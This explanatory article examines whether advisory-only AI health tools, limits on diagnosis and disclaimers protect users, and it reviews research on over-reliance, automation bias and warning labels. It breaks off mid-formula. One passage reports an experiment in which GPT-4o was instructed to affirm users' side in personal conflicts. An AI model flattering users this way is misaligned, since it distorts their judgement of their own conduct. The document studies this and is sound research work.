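# Advisory-only AI systems: do limits on autonomy and diagnosis keep people safe when they act on the advice?

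## What is an advisory-only AI system, and why might it be safe?

An advisory-only AI system gives a person information or recommendations but cannot carry out the decision itself. Examples include a chatbot that explains a blood test, software that warns a doctor about a drug interaction, and software that scores an insurance claim for a human assessor. An autonomous system's output takes effect without a person deciding each case. The claims software would be autonomous if it paid and refused claims by itself.

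People who design oversight of AI often classify it by the person's role. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) distinguishes a human in the loop, who approves each decision, from a human on the loop, who monitors and steps in on exceptions, and a human over the loop, who sets objectives and reviews overall performance. An advisory-only system always has a human in the loop, because nothing happens until somebody acts on its output. Many makers and institutions treat this as a safety measure, but whether it works depends on what people do with the advice.

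Makers of health tools usually combine the limit on autonomy with a statement that the tool does not diagnose and a disclaimer that its output may be wrong or is no substitute for professional advice. The three work in different ways, although they appear together so often that readers can mistake them for one promise. A current product shows the differences.

### ChatGPT Health and its three limits

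OpenAI launched ChatGPT Health on 7 January 2026. *Introducing ChatGPT Health* (OpenAI, 2026) describes it as a separate space inside the ChatGPT chatbot where users can connect their medical records and apps such as Apple Health, then ask how their cholesterol is trending or request a summary of recent bloodwork before an appointment. More than 230 million people a week were already asking ChatGPT about health and wellness. Access began with a small group and a waiting list.

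A wider release to US adults followed on 23 July. By then the weekly figure had passed 300 million, according to OpenAI's *Launching Health in ChatGPT* (2026). The company had also dropped the separation, after more than 70% of health conversations among people with early access took place outside the dedicated space. With the user's permission, ChatGPT can now draw on connected records in any conversation, such as one about where to eat.

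OpenAI's *Usage policies*, in the version effective from 20 November 2026, limit autonomy by forbidding "automation of high-stakes actions in sensitive areas without human review". These areas include medicine, insurance, law, housing and credit. The limit prevents a wrong output from taking effect, for example by changing a dose or refusing a claim, before anyone has looked at it. It does not restrict what a person does after reading the output, and the policies set no standard for how thorough the review must be.

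The limit on diagnosis restricts what the tool claims to do. OpenAI wrote at the January launch that Health "is not intended for diagnosis or treatment", and OpenAI's *Service terms*, updated on 13 November 2026, apply the same limit to all the company's services. This limit is meant to block a different route to harm, in which a user takes the name of a disease as a diagnosis, then starts a treatment or skips the examination that would have corrected the mistake. Anthropic takes the same position on the health features of its Claude chatbot, according to an Associated Press story in the *Sentinel Colorado*.

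Much important advice is not diagnosis. A tool that names no disease can still advise someone on whether a symptom can wait until Monday. OpenAI says that the more than 260 physicians it consulted helped shape how urgently the product encourages people to see a clinician, and researchers have since tested how well it does this. The phrase "not intended for" describes the purpose the maker states. Much regulation depends on that stated purpose, but people may use the product for something else.

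The disclaimer is meant to keep readers from trusting an answer more than they should. It does not change the answer or what the software can do. Under OpenAI's *Terms of Use* (2026), users accept that they rely on output at their "sole risk" and will not treat it as a substitute for professional advice. The July announcement is gentler. It states that ChatGPT can still make mistakes and encourages people to verify important information and discuss medical decisions with their provider.

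A product can have any of these limits without the others. For example, software that reorders a repeat prescription acts without diagnosing, while a tool that points out a suspected tumour to a radiologist comes close to diagnosing but takes no action. Either could come with or without a disclaimer.

The limits on autonomy and diagnosis can also change independently, as they did in ChatGPT. In July, ChatGPT asked by default before using connected health data. By autumn, OpenAI's help page *Health in ChatGPT* (2026) listed "Allow low-risk actions" as the default for new connections, unless the user had changed the general plugin settings. The page also describes unprompted updates when new records arrive, and gives the example of sending a running partner a training plan based on the user's health data, with extra checks before ChatGPT sends anything sensitive. ChatGPT still cannot edit a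 provider's records or write to Apple Health. The wording on diagnosis did not change while the limit on autonomy loosened a little, so "advisory-only" now describes ChatGPT's medical answers better than the product as a whole.

### The case for a person in between

The argument for safety begins with the veto. Stopping an autonomous system takes effort: someone has to notice the error and intervene in time. With an advisory system the default runs the other way, and a person can block a bad recommendation simply by doing nothing. (That helps less when the bad recommendation is itself to do nothing.)

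The person also has information that the system lacks. OpenAI gives an example in its July announcement, which is that medical records may still list a medication the patient has stopped taking. *Humans in the Loop* (Crootof, Kaminski and Price, 2023), a law review article on human oversight of algorithms, gives more general reasons. Unusual cases are especially hard for algorithms because they are rarer in the training data, and algorithms lack the tacit knowledge that people pick up from social life. If the person and the system make mistakes for different reasons, each can catch some of the other's.

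Accountability gives professionals a reason to check an AI system's advice. A doctor who acts on a recommendation can be asked to explain the decision and can lose their licence over it. Society has developed ways to question human decision-makers and find flaws in their reasoning, as Crootof, Kaminski and Price point out, while algorithmic failures can be difficult to identify afterwards. OpenAI uses this accountability in its terms for ChatGPT for Healthcare, the version for clinical organisations, which require users to exercise independent professional judgement and not to rely "primarily or solely" on the output.

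Leaving the action to people can also slow the spread of errors. A deployed model generally gives the same output for the same input, so a flaw in an autonomous system repeats in every similar case as fast as the cases arrive. When people act on one case at a time, there is a chance that somebody notices a bad outcome before the error has been repeated a thousand times. This part of the argument is stronger for a hospital ward than for a consumer chatbot. When 300 million people consult one service in a week, a shared error can still reach many of them at once, even though each person acts on a single case.

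Together, these points describe a system that works better than either the human or the AI alone. For some time, this was true in chess, where teams of a human and a program performed better than humans or programs playing alone. But Crootof, Kaminski and Price warn that a hybrid can just as easily combine the weaknesses of both. They cite reviewers who approve everything, people whose skills fade once a machine does the work, and the awkwardness of asking people to supervise a system installed because it outperforms them.

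One of their cases bears closely on advice. In 1979, staff at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant took actions that uncovered the reactor core, and the reactor partially melted down. Their instruments had shown an open valve as closed, and no instrument showed whether water covered the core. The valve display only gave information, and the staff had full power to overrule it, but they had too little else to go on. A veto protects people only when whoever holds it has some independent way of telling that the advice is wrong, which a patient who asks a chatbot about an unfamiliar symptom often lacks.

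### Over-reliance, under-reliance and automation bias

Researchers use "over-reliance" to mean following advice that is wrong, and "under-reliance" to mean rejecting advice that is right. *Monitoring Human Dependence On AI Systems With Reliance Drills* (2024) gives an example of under-reliance in which a doctor rejects an accurate AI diagnosis, with possibly fatal results. Appropriate reliance means following advice when it is right and rejecting it when it is wrong.

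All three terms refer to behaviour, whereas trust is an attitude. Ibrahim, Collins and colleagues (2025) explain in *Measuring and Mitigating Overreliance to Build Human-Compatible AI* that the two don't always match, because a person may follow a system they only half trust in order to save time or reduce their workload. Someone who has seen a program make mistakes may also avoid it even when it is accurate, a pattern psychologists call algorithm aversion. A survey in which users report distrusting chatbots is therefore weak evidence that they ignore what chatbots tell them.

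How often people agree with a system is also a poor measure. If a system is right 95% of the time, a user who accepts everything it recommends will also be right 95% of the time, despite following every piece of wrong advice. Raees and Papangelis (2026), in *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance*, review the research with this problem in mind. They count reliance as appropriate only if the person can tell correct advice from incorrect advice and acts on the difference. To measure that, an experimenter has to know the right answer, and it helps to record the participant's own decision before showing the advice. They found only 22 studies that met their criteria, and 20 of those tested novices, so this literature provides little evidence about experts at work.

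Automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's suggestion instead of checking for oneself, is one cause of over-reliance. Researchers first described it in aviation. *Michael is better than Mehmet*, a study of hiring software, quotes a definition by Mosier and colleagues that separates commission errors, in which a person follows a wrong recommendation, from omission errors, in which a person misses a problem because the machine did not flag it.

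Omission errors are easy to overlook in advisory systems because they can happen without any bad advice. The 2017 experiment *Automation bias in electronic prescribing* measured both omission and commission errors using software that raises alerts about unsafe prescriptions. Correct alerts cut prescribing errors by 58.8%, while incorrect support raised them by 86.6%. When the software failed to flag a real problem, participants missed 28.7% more errors than people working without software. Similarly, a chatbot user might read a calm summary of test results that mentions no danger and conclude that there is none.

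The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, an expert review of research on AI risks, gives two explanations for why people stop checking AI advice: they overlook signs of an error, or they believe the machine's judgement is better than their own. The report cites a randomised experiment in which 2,784 people worked on a labelling task with AI suggestions. They corrected wrong suggestions less often when a correction took extra work or when they held a more favourable view of AI. Chatbots may make this worse because they write fluently and confidently whether or not the content is right. *Augmentation or erosion?* (2026), a review of AI and clinical reasoning, calls that concern plausible but found no study that had tested it directly.

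### From wrong advice to harm

A simple product shows where an advisory limit can help. Let *N* be the number of consultations, *w* the share in which the advice is wrong, *f* the share of wrong advice that people follow, and *u* the share of the resulting mistakes that nobody catches afterwards. The number of harmful outcomes is then

$$H = N \times w \times f \times u$$

As an illustration, if 5% of 10,000 consultations give wrong advice, 500 people receive it. If 70% of them follow it, 350 act on a mistake. If 60% of those mistakes aren't caught in time, 210 people are harmed. If every output took effect automatically, *f* would be 100% and 300 people would be harmed. Letting people decide whether to follow the advice therefore prevents 90 harmful outcomes, or 30%.

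| Wrong advice followed (*f*) | Harmful outcomes | Prevented, compared with automatic effect |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 300 | 0 |
| 95% | 285 | 15 |
| 70% | 210 | 90 |
| 30% | 90 | 210 |

The limit on autonomy affects only *f*. It does not make the advice more accurate, and on these numbers an autonomous system with an error rate of 3.5% would do no more harm than the advisory one with 5%. A disclaimer also affects mainly *f*, if it has any effect. A limit on diagnosis could lower *w* by removing one class of statement that might be wrong.

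The calculation probably makes the advisory system look safer than it is, because it treats the factors as independent. People reject obvious errors and follow plausible ones, which a doctor or relative who looks at the case later may also find plausible. If *u* rises to 70% for the advice that people follow, the 350 mistakes lead to 245 harmful outcomes, and the person deciding whether to follow the advice prevents 55 instead of 90.

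The product does not include under-reliance. In the same example, 9,500 consultations end in correct advice. If users reject a tenth of it, 950 people go without correct guidance, and some of them will be worse off. A warning that makes people equally suspicious of all advice lowers *f* but also increases the number who reject correct advice. An advisory limit therefore does the most good where people reject wrong advice much more often than correct advice. Making a system advisory-only does not guarantee that they will, and *f* has to be measured by observing what people do.

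## How often do people act on AI advice?

In July 2025, the UK AI Security Institute, a government research body, let 2,302 adults ask a chatbot for advice and checked a few weeks later whether they had acted on it. The sample was broadly representative of the UK population. *People readily follow personal advice from AI* (Luettgau, Cheung and colleagues, 2025) reports that about three quarters of those who discussed a personal problem later said they had followed the chatbot's advice.

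Participants chose a subject (health, careers or relationships) and answered 16 questions about it. The researchers then randomly assigned them to one of nine groups. In eight groups, people discussed their own problem for 20 minutes with GPT-4o, which OpenAI released in May 2024. The control group chatted with the same model about a hobby or interest. The researchers told everyone that the advice came from an AI and that they should treat it with caution. Two to three weeks later, about 95% of participants answered follow-up questions about what they had done.

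Among people who had discussed a personal problem with GPT-4o, 75.6% said they had followed its advice. In the control group, which discussed hobbies, 59.5% said the same. GPT-4o also made suggestions in the hobby chats, about 0.4 per exchange, and most people apparently followed some of them. Discussing a personal problem added 16 percentage points to this already high rate. The percentages are self-reported, so some people may have counted things they would have done anyway, and others may have given the answer they thought the researchers wanted.

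The eight groups differed in the instructions the researchers gave the model. Some instructions stressed safety, some asked for concrete steps, and some included the participant's personal details and questionnaire answers. Only the personal information made a detectable difference, raising the share who followed the advice from 73.6% to 77.7%. The effect was small, but the model had little information to work with. Luettgau and colleagues suspect the effect would be larger for a commercial chatbot that remembers hundreds of conversations.

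People were only a little more careful when the problem was serious. The researchers measured severity by combining each participant's own rating with one that an AI model made from the transcript. The share of people who said they had followed the advice was highest for problems of intermediate severity and lowest for those of very high severity, where it was still 62%. The stakes of the advice, which an AI model scored by how consequential the suggested step was, how hard it would be to reverse and how long it would take, made no detectable difference. More than 60% of people given advice at the upper end of that scale said they had followed it. These comparisons are correlational, because the researchers could not randomly assign people serious problems. They also describe most of the problems as relatively low-stakes, so the trial provides little evidence about decisions such as whether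 to stop taking a heart medicine.

People followed health advice most often (73.0%), followed by relationship advice (70.5%) and career advice (64.8%). Younger people and experienced chatbot users were more likely to follow advice. The advice had little lasting effect on how people felt. At the follow-up, those who had discussed a problem scored no better on a combined measure of well-being than those who had talked about hobbies.

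The trial cannot show whether people follow bad advice, because the researchers made sure that participants received almost none. A second model, trained on ratings by clinicians, career coaches and relationship counsellors, checked every reply, and the system replaced any it flagged as harmful. After reviewing the flagged replies, the researchers judged that 0.09% of all the chatbot's messages were potentially harmful. Without the filter, 22 of the 2,302 participants would have seen at least one. So 75.6% is the rate at which people say they follow advice that is mostly acceptable. The value of an advisory limit depends on how often people follow wrong advice. That rate could be lower if they notice that something is wrong with the advice.

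### When the advice is wrong

In *People over trust AI-generated medical responses*, Shekar, Pataranutaporn and colleagues (2024) took 150 questions from HealthTap, an online service where physicians answer the public's medical questions, and had GPT-3, an early OpenAI model, also answer them. Four physicians graded the AI answers, rating 56% as high accuracy and 44% as low accuracy.

In the main experiment, 96 people each read ten answers without knowing whether a doctor or an AI had written them. They imagined they were the patient and rated, from one to five, how inclined they would be to follow the advice.

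| Source of the answer | Inclined to follow (1–5) | Trustworthy (1–5) | Judged valid |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI, high accuracy | 4.00 | 4.26 | 95% |
| AI, low accuracy | 3.85 | 4.06 | 87% |
| Doctor | 3.68 | 3.85 | 81% |

The differences in willingness to follow the advice were not statistically significant. The most relevant comparison for an advisory limit is between accurate and inaccurate AI answers, where the gap was 0.15 points on a five-point scale. If participants had been able to spot the errors, they should have been much less willing to follow the inaccurate answers.

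This result is limited evidence because the participants were not ill and only said what they would do. An answer could also be classed as low-accuracy when most of the physicians marked it "maybe", so many of these answers may have been doubtful but not dangerous. GPT-3 is several generations old, and newer models make different and probably fewer mistakes. Shekar and colleagues expect people to find the remaining mistakes just as hard to see, which is plausible, but they did not test it.

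Participants in that experiment did not know that they were reading an AI's answers, but in another experiment, on moral advice, the AI influenced people who did know. In *ChatGPT's inconsistent moral advice influences users' judgment*, Krügel, Ostermaier and Uhl (2023) asked ChatGPT in December 2022 whether it would be right to sacrifice one person to save five. Small changes in the wording of the question affected whether its answer supported or opposed the sacrifice. The researchers showed one of these answers to US residents, who then judged a version of the trolley problem, a thought experiment about this choice.

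The follow-up paper *ChatGPT's advice drives moral judgments with or without justification* (Krügel, Ostermaier and Uhl, 2025) reports responses to a version of the trolley dilemma in which the only way to stop a runaway trolley from killing five people is to push a stranger off a bridge into its path. Among participants who knew that the advice came from ChatGPT, 63% of those who had read an argument for the sacrifice thought it right to push him, compared with 25% of those who had read an argument against it. A replication had very similar results (70% and 27%). When the researchers removed ChatGPT's reasoning and left only its verdict, the shares were 77% and 23%, so the reasoning made no detectable difference.

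People were randomly assigned the advice they read, so the difference between the groups measures the advice's influence, but not over-reliance, because the trolley problem has no agreed right answer. The judgements also had no consequences for anyone. The first experiment's results cover only the 767 of 1,851 people who could correctly say afterwards what the advice had been and where it came from, and they had probably paid more attention to it than the rest. ChatGPT has also changed, and by the time of the follow-up paper it recognised the dilemma and declined to take a side.

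When Krügel and colleagues asked participants whether they would have made the same judgement without the advice, 80% said yes. But the judgements participants believed they would have made on their own also differed according to the advice they had read, so people had adopted the chatbot's position and thought it was their own. Studies that rely on people to report whether they "followed" a chatbot may therefore miss some of its influence, although self-reports in the AI Security Institute's trial could also overstate it.

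Later experiments suggest that this influence has limits. Ikeda (2024), in *Inconsistent advice by ChatGPT influences decision making in various areas*, ran two studies with 1,925 people in total and found that ChatGPT's advice affected decisions about as much as an expert's, though some advice, such as to take a small reward immediately, had no effect. *Tailored to you* (2026) describes an experiment by Landes and colleagues in which few people adopted moral advice that came with a bad justification. That fits Krügel's result if a poor argument gives readers something to object to that a bare verdict doesn't.

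### When correct advice does not get through

People can also fail to benefit from a model that can produce the right answer. *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public* (Bean, Payne and colleagues, *Nature Medicine*, 2026) reports a trial run from Oxford in which 1,298 UK adults worked through medical scenarios as if they were at home with the symptoms. In one, a 20-year-old student suddenly develops a terrible headache at the cinema. Three doctors wrote the ten scenarios and agreed on the best course of action for each, on a five-step scale from self-care to calling an ambulance. Four other doctors listed the conditions that a reader should consider.

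Participants had to choose a course of action and name the conditions behind their choice. The researchers randomly assigned them to use GPT-4o, Meta's Llama 3 or Command R+ (which searches the web before it answers), or to a control group. People in the control group used whatever they normally would, mostly a search engine or their own knowledge. The researchers also gave each scenario directly to the models.

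| Model | Named a relevant condition, working alone | Mentioned one when talking to a participant | Chose the best action, working alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 94.7% | 65.7% | 64.7% |
| Llama 3 | 99.2% | 67.0% | 48.8% |
| Command R+ | 90.8% | 73.2% | 55.5% |

Participants using any of these models named a relevant condition in fewer than 34.5% of cases and chose the best action in fewer than 44.2%. The control group chose the best action about as often and had 1.76 times the odds of naming a relevant condition. With or without a chatbot, participants tended to underestimate how urgent the situation was.

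Information was lost in two places, first when participants described the scenario to the model. The models had the whole scenario when they worked alone, but participants had to decide which details to type in. In 16 of the 30 conversations that Bean and colleagues read closely, the opening message gave only part of the necessary information. In seven of those, the participant added symptoms later. A doctor would normally ask questions to draw out these details, because patients often don't know which symptoms matter.

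Correct suggestions were also lost between the model's reply and the participant's final answer. The models mentioned a relevant condition in roughly two thirds to three quarters of conversations, but at most about half of those correct suggestions reached the final answers. On average, a model offered 2.21 possible conditions, of which 34.0% were correct, and participants listed 1.33, of which 38.7% were correct. Participants discarded many of the chatbot's suggestions, yet their choices were barely more accurate than the full list. This is a serious problem for the idea of a human veto, because participants rejected correct suggestions almost as readily as wrong ones.

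The models also made errors. Two participants described the symptoms of a subarachnoid haemorrhage, a bleed around the brain, in very similar words. One was correctly advised to seek emergency care, and the other was told to lie down in a dark room. Participants had no reliable way to tell whether the advice they received was correct. One participant explained their choice by saying that "the AI seemed pretty confident".

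The researchers collected these data between August and October 2024, and people now use much stronger models. Better models could close part of the gap by asking for missing symptoms and giving one clear recommendation instead of a list. Bean and colleagues call their results a lower bound on performance, though they doubt that higher scores on medical tests will automatically lead to better results with real users. When they replaced the participants with an AI playing the patient, it named a relevant condition in 60.7% of cases, far more often than people did, so a developer who tested only with simulated patients would have missed most of the problem. The participants were also paid £2.25 to act out a scenario, and someone with a real headache might describe it more fully and read the answer more carefully.

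### What people report doing in everyday life

Surveys cover real illnesses and decisions, but they provide less information about what the chatbot told each person. For its *Tracking Poll on Health Information and Trust* (2026), the US health research organisation KFF interviewed 1,343 adults in February and March and found that 32% had used AI for health information or advice in the past year. Sixteen per cent of all adults had used it to help decide whether to see a doctor or seek medical care, which is a form of triage even if the product doesn't claim to offer it. PBS spoke to an assistant principal who sometimes works 70-hour weeks and asks ChatGPT or Microsoft Copilot whether a complaint is worth taking time off for an appointment.

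Among people who had asked AI about their physical health, 58% said they later followed up with a doctor or other provider, compared with 42% of those who had asked about their mental health. Of all adults under 30, 21% had used AI for physical health advice and not followed up, about twice the share among older people.

These figures show how often no professional is there to catch a mistake, but they don't measure how many people followed the AI's advice. Someone who asks how long a cold lasts has no reason to see a doctor afterwards, and someone who does see one may have booked the appointment first. In the same poll, 41% of users said a major reason for using AI was to look things up before deciding whether to see a provider. Standard disclaimers tell people to consult a professional, but 19% of users said a major reason for turning to AI was that they could not afford to, and 18% cited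 having no regular provider or being unable to get an appointment.

In the June 2026 edition of KFF's *Tracking Poll on Health Information and Trust*, 29% of US adults said they used AI for health information at least monthly, up from 17% two years earlier. Of these monthly users, 69% were confident that they could tell true health information from false when it came from a chatbot. Shekar's experiment gives reason to doubt this confidence, because participants rated accurate and inaccurate answers similarly.

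An earlier survey suggests more caution. In May 2024, Yun and Bickmore asked 297 people from several countries about the sources they had used for health information over the past year (*Online Health Information–Seeking in the Era of Large Language Models*, 2025).

| Source | Followed the advice | Cross-checked it |
|---|---|---|
| Health websites | 65.0% | 31.0% |
| Search engines | 63.2% | 49.5% |
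| Health forums | 58.3% | 22.6% |
| Social media | 50.0% | 36.4% |
| AI chatbots | 48.4% | 19.4% |

People followed advice from chatbots less often than advice from any other source in this table, even though they rated the quality of the information about the same. They also cross-checked chatbots least, so they probably didn't reject the advice because they had looked it up and found it wrong. The difference may come from the questions they asked. Chatbot users were less likely to ask about medication than people who used search engines or health websites, and many of their questions were about diet and fitness, where advice is easy to ignore.

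Only 63 people in the survey had used a chatbot for health, so the 48.4% has a margin of error of about 12 percentage points either way. It is also hard to compare with the 73.0% for health conversations in the AI Security Institute's trial. Participants in that trial reported on one recent conversation in which they had sought help with a problem of their own, while Yun and Bickmore's respondents reported on a whole year of searches, some of which may have produced only facts, with no advice to follow.

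### Advice that changes nothing

The strongest contrary evidence comes from experiments that recorded people's decisions instead of asking about them. In *People prefer AI to human advice in multi-turn conversations* (Maier, Wong and colleagues, 2026), participants made a donation decision with real consequences after talking to an AI chatbot, talking to another person, or receiving no advice. They judged the AI advisers more rational, trustworthy and convincing than the human ones, and the chatbots shared more facts and stated their opinion more often. However, donations did not differ between the three groups.

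*Do People Follow AI Advice?* (2026) also reports that people changed their choices little in an experiment where 400 people chose how to invest a pension and received an AI recommendation. The researchers measured how far each person's choice was from the recommendation before and after they saw it. For every point of distance beforehand, 0.925 points remained afterwards, so people who started far from the recommendation mostly stayed far from it.

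These results weaken any conclusion based on ratings. Maier's participants found the chatbot convincing but gave the same amounts as everyone else, so Shekar's participants, who expressed willingness to follow the advice, might not have acted on it either. The results also suggest a less worrying reading of the 75.6%, in which many people "followed" advice that agreed with what they already meant to do. However, people in the AI Security Institute's trial were more likely to report following advice that had surprised them, which counts against that reading.

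A better explanation may be that people in the donation and pension experiments already had a position on the decision they were asked to make. Most adults have some idea of how generous they want to be, and the pension participants had made a choice before they received the advice. People in the trial asked for help with a problem they had not solved. A patient with an unfamiliar symptom is closer to the people in the trial, so the donation and pension experiments give little reason to expect that such a patient would resist wrong advice.

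## Do disclaimers change what people do?

Most participants in the AI Security Institute's trial said they had followed the chatbot's advice, despite a warning to treat it with caution. Everyone received the warning, so we can't tell whether more would have followed the advice without it. To measure a disclaimer's effect, researchers have to show it to only some people, and several teams have now done so.

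### How a warning can fail

A warning changes what a reader does only if they notice it, understand it, judge that it matters for the answer they are reading, and act on that judgment.

People tend to stop reading a warning they see repeatedly, such as the same notice under a recipe and under advice about chest pain. Psychologists call this habituation. Bo, Wan and Anderson (2025), in *To Rely or Not to Rely?*, compare it with alarm fatigue, in which people learn to ignore alarms that are usually false. They suspect that a fixed disclaimer works best on new or occasional users. Habituation may be worst with accurate systems, because nearly all of their warnings appear next to correct answers.

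Generic warnings have a different problem. Anyone can understand that a chatbot makes mistakes, but the warning doesn't identify which answers are wrong, so a reader can agree with it and still assume that the answer they are reading is fine. Ibrahim, Cheng and colleagues (2026), in *Warning labels shift perceptions of sycophantic AI, but not its influence*, connect this with the third-person effect, in which people accept that a bias affects others but doubt that it affects them.

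Readers may also take a warning as a sign of honesty. One participant in *The Transparency Trap* (Todkar, 2026) said that a disclaimer made the AI seem aware of its limitations, which increased their confidence in what it said. This is weak evidence, because the study had 52 participants, who rated their own trust, and the position of the disclaimer made no significant difference. Participants also rated the disclaimer's influence on them at 3.12 out of 5 when there was no disclaimer, so their ratings are a poor measure of what influenced them.

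A reader who takes the warning seriously may still be unable to check the answer. *Hallucinations in Organization-backed AI advisors* (Blanchard, Garvey and O'Laughlin, 2026) separates scepticism (realising that an answer may need checking), verification (checking it) and reliance (letting it affect the decision). A patient might doubt an answer, search for an hour, find nothing they can understand and follow the answer anyway.

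TechRepublic's *AI Chatbot Warnings May Not Stop Hallucinations, Researchers Say* (July 2026) covers their review. It correctly reports the conclusion that general warnings had weak and mixed effects, but only three of the 18 studies in the review's main table tested a general warning. All 18 studies examined reliance, but only six examined verification and only two examined scepticism, so researchers usually can't tell at which step a warning failed.

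### Testing the standard warning

Two of those three studies used ChatGPT's own notice, "ChatGPT can make mistakes. Check important info." Kıyak, Coşkun and Budakoğlu (2026), in *'ChatGPT can make mistakes' warnings fail*, showed it to some of 186 medical students in a randomised trial. Each student chose a diagnosis for three cases, each written to fit two different diagnoses, and then saw feedback, attributed to ChatGPT, arguing for the other one. Students switched in 15.9% of cases with the warning and 15.3% without it.

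The result is less conclusive than the title suggests. The warning could plausibly have done anything from roughly halving the odds of switching to multiplying them by about two and a half. The students also gave ChatGPT's opinion only half the weight that people gave to advice in earlier research, so there was little reliance for the warning to reduce. Because the cases were deliberately ambiguous, the trial could not show whether a warning helps people reject wrong advice in particular.

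Readers in another experiment were easier to influence. For *Countering AI-generated misinformation with pre-emptive source discreditation and debunking*, Spearing, Gile and colleagues (2025) used ChatGPT 3.5 to write a one-sided article in favour of trickle-down economics, the theory that tax cuts for the rich benefit everyone, and tested it on 603 US adults. People who read the article agreed with its claims more than people who read an unrelated one, whether they thought a human or ChatGPT had written it. Adding ChatGPT's standard warning at the end did not significantly change their agreement or their trust in AI.

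Spearing and colleagues also had one group read a much longer warning before the article, 174 words on why AI-generated text can be biased or false. The warning lowered trust in AI-generated information but did not significantly reduce the article's influence. In a second experiment, correcting the article's specific claims did reduce its influence, and combining the correction with the long warning eliminated it. Such corrections would be hard to use as a chatbot safeguard, because a company that knew which answers needed correcting could fix the answers themselves.

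### Lower trust, similar decisions

Economic theory is remote from most people's lives, and they might take a warning more seriously when the subject is their own behaviour. Ibrahim and colleagues had 2,610 people discuss a real conflict in their lives with a version of GPT-4o instructed to treat the user's actions as reasonable and justified. Some people saw no warning, while others saw one of three banners that stayed above the chat. The mildest said only that the chatbot was an AI. The second also said that it might agree with users when they were wrong, and the third added that such agreement had been shown to harm relationships and well-being.

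The mildest banner had no detectable effect. The other two lowered trust in the chatbot by 0.11 to 0.18 standard deviations, depending on the kind of trust. But people remained about as sure that they had been in the right, and were no more willing to apologise or make amends. Ibrahim and colleagues conclude that such warnings may create a false sense of protection, because they change what people think of the system without reliably reducing its influence.

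The strongest warning lowered trust in the chatbot's performance by 0.11 standard deviations and people's belief that they were right by 0.09. These effects are similar in size, although only the first was statistically significant. The true effect on belief could be zero or as large as 0.20, so the experiment makes a large benefit very unlikely without ruling out a small one. The researchers measured people's intentions straight after the chat and did not check whether anyone later apologised.

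The banners did not change how much people felt understood and cared for during the conversation. Ibrahim and colleagues suggest that flattery may influence people through those feelings, which a factual warning does not change. If so, the result may apply more to personal advice than to questions about drug doses, where people have less reason to want a particular answer.

### Warnings that reduced errors

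The best evidence in favour of warnings comes from *Warning people about the risk of AI error* (Vicente and Matute, 2026). Participants played doctors diagnosing a fictional disease from pictures of tissue. For some participants, a sample with more dark cells than light ones was positive, and for others it was negative. A simulated AI labelled 60 samples and was wrong on ten, all of which had the same ratio of dark to light cells. The table gives participants' error rates on those ten samples. Figures for the second experiment are averaged across two versions of the task.

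| Experiment | Message before the task | Errors with the message | Errors without it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (175 people) | 20% of recommendations are wrong | 13% | 29% |
| 1 | 80% of recommendations are correct | 20% | 29% |
| 2 (198 people) | AI can be biased and make errors | 17% | 30% |
| 3 (243 people) | AI can be biased and make errors | 32% | 35% |

In the first experiment, telling participants that 20% of recommendations were wrong reduced errors significantly only in the second half of the AI-assisted task, as uninformed participants came to follow the AI more. Telling them that 80% were correct gives the same information but had no significant effect. This suggests that companies that want people to be careful should state an error rate instead of an accuracy rate, although the difference between the two messages was not significant.

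In the second experiment, a general warning also cut errors substantially. But when the third experiment repeated the second, the same warning had almost no effect while the AI was giving advice. People in the third experiment who worked without the AI made errors on only 4% of these samples. Participants with the AI, warned or not, were therefore making mistakes they could easily have avoided alone.

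In the third experiment, 85% of the warned participants and 81% of the unwarned ones said they had spotted errors in the AI's recommendations, and both groups estimated its error rate at about 20%, close to the true figure of 17%. Many of them understood that the AI made mistakes and followed its wrong advice anyway. The warning seems not to have made them act on what they knew.

Vicente and Matute put more weight on what happened after they switched the AI off. On the same type of sample, participants who had received the warning then made errors 15% of the time, compared with 24% for those who had not and 6% for people who had never used the AI. Only the unwarned group did significantly worse than the people who had never used the AI. Vicente and Matute conclude that the warning kept people from picking up the AI's bias, but the difference between the warned and unwarned groups was not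 significant, which weakens the evidence for that conclusion.

The task also gave warnings an unusually good chance of working, because anyone who doubted the AI could count the coloured cells in the picture. Patients often have no such way to check advice, so a warning that barely works in this task will probably have less effect on them.

### The cost of a warning that works

Because a warning can also put people off good advice, Bo and colleagues measured the response to good and bad advice separately. They gave 400 US adults two difficult logic questions from the LSAT, the American law school admission test, and asked them to estimate the number of chickpeas or jellybeans in two photographs of jars. People answered on their own, saw advice from GPT-4o and then answered again. The researchers varied whether the advice was good or bad and paid small bonuses for correct answers.

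One group saw the advice unchanged. A second saw each piece of advice followed by a disclaimer that began "Remember to verify this information and adapt it to your specific problem". A third saw the advice with coloured highlighting on words the model had been less certain about. A fourth saw only the reasoning and had to work out the answer themselves. The table shows the results for the logic questions, counting only cases where the advice differed from the person's first answer.

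| Form of the advice | Followed correct advice | Followed wrong advice |
|---|---|---|
| Unchanged | 66% | 56% |
| With a disclaimer | 71% | 44% |
| Uncertain words highlighted | 52% | 38% |
| Answer left out | 58% | 37% |

Without any intervention, people followed wrong advice almost as often as correct advice. All three changes reduced over-reliance, but highlighting and leaving out the answer seem to have made people follow less of the correct advice too, although those decreases were not statistically significant on their own. Only the disclaimer made people better at telling correct advice from wrong advice. Bo and colleagues measure this by dividing the rate at which people followed correct advice by the rate at which they followed wrong advice, so a score of 1 means people could not tell the difference. The disclaimer raised the score from 1.17 to 1.62.

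The disclaimer did not have the same effect with the jars. With it, people followed bad advice 53% of the time instead of 61%, and good advice 74% instead of 80%, counting advice as followed when they moved more than halfway towards the suggested number. Neither change was significant, and the score hardly changed, from 1.32 to 1.38.

The success on the logic questions may be partly luck. It rests on about 100 people per group answering two questions each, and a difference that large would occur by chance 4% of the time. With three interventions and two tasks, one such result would not be surprising. The disclaimer also did not significantly improve people's final accuracy on either task. It did seem to help people judge how confident to be on the logic questions. Those who saw it gained less confidence from following wrong advice than from following correct advice, while the other groups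 showed no such difference.

Half of the advice on the logic questions was wrong, so caution did little harm. With real chatbots, which are right much more often, caution makes people reject more good advice. Suppose a chatbot gives 1,000 answers, 900 of them right, and people follow 80% of both the right and the wrong ones. Suppose a warning then lowers this to 70% for right answers and 60% for wrong ones. People are now better at telling right answers from wrong ones, and they follow 20 fewer wrong answers, but they also follow 90 fewer right ones. The warning does more good than harm only if following a wrong answer is more than 4.5 times as harmful as missing a right one.

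In general, let *p* be the share of answers that are right, *a* the fall in how often people follow right answers, and *b* the fall for wrong answers. The warning is worthwhile if

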